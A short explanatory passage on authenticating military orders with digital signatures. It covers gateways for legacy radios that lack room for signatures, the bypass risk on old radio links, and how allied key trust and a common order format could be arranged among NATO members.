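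Old equipment is harder to change. A radio from the 1990s, for example, may have no room for a signature in its messages. An army could put a computer, called a gateway, in front of the radio to check the signed order and pass on an unsigned command. The log would then prove that the order reached the gateway, but anyone who could transmit on the old radio link could still bypass the check.

To work together, allies would have to agree on whose keys to trust. NATO's 32 members would need 496 agreements if every pair negotiated separately. A shared authority that vouched for each country's root key would reduce that to 32, but somebody would have to run it. The allies would also need a common format for orders, with agreed definitions of target classes such as "armed vehicle".
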